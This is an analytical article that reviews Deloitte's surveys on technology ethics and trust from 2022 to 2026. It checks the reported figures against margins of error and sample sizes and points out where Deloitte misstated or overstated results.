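In 2024, 46% of respondents picked cognitive technologies as the greatest source of social good, up from 39% in 2023 and 33% in 2022. The share who picked them as the most severe ethical risk was 54%, down from 57% in 2023.

The fall in worry between 2023 and 2024 is too small to mean much because it is within the margin of error, which is about 3.3 percentage points for two random samples of these sizes (1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/1,717 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,848)). The seven-point rise in optimism is more than twice that margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

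Another result casts doubt on the idea that people had become less worried about AI. The share of respondents who named digital reality, which overlaps with AI, as the greatest risk rose from 11% to 16%. The combined share for digital reality and cognitive technologies rose from 68% to 70%.

In Deloitte's press release, Ammanath explained the optimism by suggesting that widespread use of generative AI "may have raised respondents' familiarity and confidence" in it. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Deloitte asked how far each respondent's company had got with generative AI, so it could have checked whether people at the companies that used it most were the most optimistic, but it published no such comparison. Some of AI's gain may also reflect disappointment with other technologies. Since 2022, the share of respondents who named digital reality as the greatest source of good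 had fallen from 14% to 9%, and the share who named distributed ledgers had fallen from 9% to 4%.

Data privacy was the main worry about generative AI, with 40% of respondents ranking it first. Data provenance came next, at 12%. The 2023 figure for privacy, 22%, isn't comparable with the 2024 figure.

Mandatory training in technology ethics reached 80% of respondents, seven points more than in 2022. Of those trained, 70% said it changed their behaviour when working on technology, up from 65% in 2023. People tend to overrate how much a course has changed them, and Deloitte had no independent check on their answers. Ammanath told Compliance Week, a trade publication, that employees wanted to learn more and that companies needed clearer and more consistent policies on AI.

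### The 53% without standards

In 2024, 53% of respondents said their company had no ethical standards for emerging technologies, or were unsure. The headline totals had been 87% in 2022 and 89% in 2023, but the drop almost certainly doesn't mean that companies made enormous progress in a year, because Deloitte had changed what it was measuring. The earlier totals covered specific principles for technologies other than AI, while the 2024 question was about "defined ethical standards for developing emerging technologies", including AI.

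If a company wrote principles for AI in 2021 and has done nothing since, an employee who knew about them would have been among the 87% in 2022 but could have answered "yes" in 2024.

Deloitte called the 2024 answers "similar to previous years' surveys" but didn't give the earlier figures. The closest published figure is probably from 2023, when 49% of respondents had ethical principles for AI, according to Ammanath. In 2024, 47% reported ethical standards, a difference within the margin of error.

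The 53% appears to consist of 39% who answered "no" and 14% who were unsure. If so, missing standards were a more common problem than poor communication, though some who answered "no" may not have known about their company's standards.

### The 27% with distinct principles for generative AI

Deloitte's press release also reported that 27% of respondents said their company had distinct ethical standards for generative AI. The other 73% may include companies that applied the same principles to generative AI as to AI in general, since that was one of the possible answers. The remaining options were that the company had no principles for AI, and "unsure".

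The shares for these three answers were 37%, 27% and 9%. The 37% appears to be the share whose companies used their general AI principles, and the 9% is consistent with the share who were unsure, which ranged from 5% to 15% on similar questions in the report. If so, 64% of respondents said their companies had principles that covered generative AI. Even if the share using general principles was 27% instead, the total would be 54%, still a majority.

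General principles may be enough for some purposes. A rule that staff must not share customers' data with outsiders applies to chatbots as much as to other software. But principles written before 2022 are unlikely to cover invented facts or the copyright of generated images.

The figure can't be compared directly with the 2023 figure either, when 44% were sure their company had principles for using generative AI. Deloitte didn't offer general AI principles as a separate answer that year, so some respondents whose companies had only those may have answered "no". Compliance Week didn't distinguish between the two and reported that 27% had distinct standards "for AI".

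### Seventeen people in Generation Z

The third claim is about trust. Deloitte asked respondents whether they "buy in" to their organisation's messages about ethical standards for emerging technologies. In its press release, Deloitte reported that agreement among Generation Z, people born from 1997 on, fell from 81% in 2023 to 65% in 2024, and suggested that trust was declining more among younger people.

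The 2024 figure comes from 17 people, 11 of whom said yes. If three more had agreed, the share would have been 82%, slightly higher than in 2023. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a range from a small sample, gives a rough 95% range of 41% to 83%. The 2023 figure falls within that range, so the survey provides no good evidence that Generation Z's view changed.

The result for millennials is much more reliable. Their agreement fell from 87% to 77%, and the 2024 figure comes from 608 people, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Agreement in the whole sample fell from 89% to 81%, also far more than chance would explain, although changes in who took part may account for some of the drop. Older respondents were more positive in 2024, with 90% of baby boomers agreeing. Deloitte's evidence for a difference between generations was therefore the millennial result, but it reported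 the more dramatic, less reliable figure beside it.

It's less clear what people were agreeing with. Deloitte put the question to almost the whole sample, including those who had just said that their company had no standards or that they didn't know of any. At least 81 + 53 − 100 = 34% of respondents were in that group and still bought in to the company's messages. Many of them were probably expressing general goodwill towards their employer.

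### Ethics officers and the role of government

In the summary of the 2024 report, Deloitte described chief ethics officers as "increasingly common", but the share of respondents who said their company had one or a similar role barely changed, from 25% in 2022 to 26% in both 2023 and 2024. In early 2024 Ammanath had told ZDNET that chief ethics officers and trust officers had become "a mainstay", which is hard to reconcile with about three-quarters of respondents not reporting such a role.

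Of the 475 respondents who had such an officer, 68% said the role made them feel more responsible for ethical decisions about technology, and 81% thought the officer had enough staff, budget and support. One worry about appointing an ethics officer is that everyone else will leave ethics to that person, but only 3% said they felt less responsible. Deloitte asked how people felt and did not check whether they made different decisions. Only 16% of all respondents said a chief ethics officer set their organisation's ethical standards, while 67% named the executive leadership.

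Support for a larger government role in setting ethical standards rose from 61% in 2022 to 71% in 2023, and was 69% in 2024. Sampling error could explain the second change but not the first. Within North America, support grew from 53% to 63% in two years. This is better evidence of a real shift than the overall trend, because it doesn't depend on how many people Deloitte surveyed in each region.

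In Deloitte's 2024 survey, more respondents wanted federal governments to work with business on defining standards (74%) than wanted them to set regulations (60%). In Europe, 34% said their organisation had already changed its use of AI because of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU Council had approved only in May 2024. In North America, 20% reported changes in response to the US executive order on AI of October 2023.

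### What executives said

Deloitte also ran several short polls of executives. GamesBeat's *Execs see risks of operating without ethical tech standards* describes the earliest, a poll of 200 executives from 16 to 20 March 2023, before the second and third editions. In it, 69% wanted the federal government to work with business on ethical standards. This is a separate result from the 69% in the 2024 survey who wanted government to play a larger role. The executives polled in 2023 worried most about harm to their own workforce, with 60% naming staff turnover and 58% naming distress among workers, while respondents to the 2024 survey ranked reputational damage first.

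Deloitte polled 100 US executives in January 2024 and another 100 that June. Both groups included owners, partners, board members, chief executives and other senior officers. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten points for percentages near 50.

In the January poll, 49% said their organisation had policies or guidelines on the ethical use of AI, and 37% said they were nearly ready to introduce them. *Importance of ethical AI guidelines and policies corresponds with revenue growth* (2024), the release on the poll, reports that 55% of the executives associated the importance of ethical guidelines with revenue growth. Despite the title, this is an opinion and doesn't show that companies with guidelines grew faster. Among the staff surveyed for the third edition, only 3% chose revenue growth as the main reason for their organisation's policies on ethical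 technology, while 34% chose compliance with regulations. The questions differ, since an executive could value several benefits and the staff had to choose one reason, but the gap is very wide.

In June, 77% of the executives were confident that their workforce could make ethical decisions about AI, but only 24% let professionals decide independently how to use it. These findings are compatible, since a manager may trust an accountant's judgement and still want a second opinion before the accountant gives a client's records to a chatbot. Deloitte also defined "how AI is used" so broadly, from casual use of a chatbot to building AI tools, that a company with different rules for each could not answer accurately.

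The average hides a sharp divide by company size:

| Who could decide how AI was used, June 2024 | Revenue under $1 billion (58 executives) | Revenue of $1 billion or more (42 executives) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, independently | 3% | 52% |
| Professionals who had completed required training | 0% | 17% |
| Professionals, with a manager's approval | 19% | 2% |
| A business or department leader | 17% | 17% |
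| Only directors and above | 50% | 12% |
| An AI review board | 10% | 0% |

Of the 24 executives who let professionals decide alone, 22 worked at the larger companies. Even with so few people, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large. Deloitte wrongly stated that professionals could make the decisions at 79% of the larger companies, but the two relevant answers, 52% and 17%, add up to 69%.

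When Deloitte (2024) announced the June results, it quoted Ammanath as saying that governance should hold both leaders and employees accountable. The executives described their own governance very favourably. Of those surveyed, 98% said their organisation assessed ethics at one or more stages of AI development, though only 46% had an ethical AI review committee and 24% had compliance standards for ethical AI. In the 2023 staff survey, 56% of respondents had said their company had no process for reviewing the ethics of new technology. The two surveys differ in year, sample and wording, and an executive may count a brief discussion before a launch as an assessment. The executives were also describing arrangements they were responsible for, so they had an obvious reason to be generous.

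### No sign of a fourth edition

Deloitte published an edition of the report each year from 2022 to 2024, but does not appear to have published a fourth by December 2026. In September 2024 Deloitte placed the Technology Trust Ethics practice in its US Purpose & DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) Office. It is unclear what became of the practice after that.

Ammanath's title had already changed by then. Deloitte called her its US Technology Trust Ethics leader in March 2024 and its Trustworthy AI leader in August. Deloitte now describes her on its global site as head of the Global Deloitte AI Institute and leader of "Trustworthy Tech Ethics". On its US site, it says she leads the institute and Deloitte's AI Academy and AI Incubator, but mentions no ethics role.

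Neither profile has a date, but the US one is probably newer, because it lists a second book, *Zero Latency Leadership*, as well as *Trustworthy AI*. It also lists her as a board member of the World Economic Forum's Centre for Trustworthy Technology, which Deloitte helped found. She most likely still runs the institute and no longer leads Deloitte's work on technology ethics.

### Workers' trust in AI in 2025

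Deloitte continued to ask about trust in a different series, the TrustID index, which covers workers in general, not just those who work with new technology. Workers say whether they agree with statements about their employer's AI tools, such as that the tools give accurate results. The score for each statement is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree, so it can range from −100 to +100.

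The trust score for employers' generative AI fell from 24 in February 2025 to 12 in August and September, then recovered to 16 in October, according to Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025). Throughout this period, more workers trusted the tools than distrusted them. Deloitte described the change as a 35% drop "since May", but its monthly figures show the drop was since February.

Percentage changes in a score like this can mislead, because the same drop in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. In *Bridging the AI Trust Gap* (2025), Slack-Jorgensen reported that employees' trust had fallen by 31% for generative AI and 89% for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, between May and July 2025. The *Workforce Trust with AI* issue for those months gives these figures for frontline workers only. Their score for agentic AI fell 12 points, from 14 to 2. Among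 all workers, it fell from 18 to 7, a drop of 61%.

The index also has better data on Generation Z. Between August and October 2025, Deloitte surveyed 1,189 people from that generation, and their score for employers' generative AI was 22, the highest of any generation. Millennials scored 17, Generation X 10 and baby boomers 8. These scores don't refute the 2024 result, because trusting an AI tool isn't the same as believing a company's messages about ethics. But they are a good reason not to treat that result, which rests on 17 people, as proof that young workers are the least trusting.

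Rank made an even bigger difference than age. Senior leaders scored 29, while staff below manager level scored 6 or 7. This may help explain why Deloitte's polls of executives were so positive. Among workers with generative AI available at work, 37% said they used unapproved tools, down from 43% in the previous quarter.

### AI governance in 2026

Deloitte's AI Institute published *State of AI in the Enterprise* in January 2026. For the report, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All were directors or above and were directly involved in their company's AI projects, so they were more senior than many respondents to the ethics surveys and closer to the decisions.

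Only 30% considered their company highly prepared in risk and governance, up six percentage points from a year earlier. Data privacy and security was the most common worry, at 73%. Some leaders told Deloitte in interviews that AI models had gone into production without formal oversight, and one had found that the company had no clear list of the AI tools it was running.

Twenty-one percent of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing AI agents, which can make purchases, send messages or change other systems without a person approving each step. 74% expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and Deloitte concluded that agents were "scaling faster than the guardrails". That may be right, but the 74% is a forecast, and only 23% made at least moderate use of agents at the time of the survey. Deloitte did not report whether the companies with mature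 governance were mostly the ones already using agents. If they were, governance was keeping up with use quite well, but if they were mostly other companies, the problem was worse than the headline figures suggest.

Deloitte's (2026) press release gives the 21% as a share of companies that planned to use agents, whereas the report gives it as a share of all companies surveyed. If the release were right and no other company had a mature model, about 16% of all companies surveyed would have one.

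Later in 2026, Deloitte asked North American chief financial officers about AI governance. Their main concerns were uncertain costs, transparency and risk management, according to Deloitte Insights' *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026). In October, Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026) covered the return on companies' spending and reported that 81% of the companies surveyed were making and carrying out decisions faster with AI.
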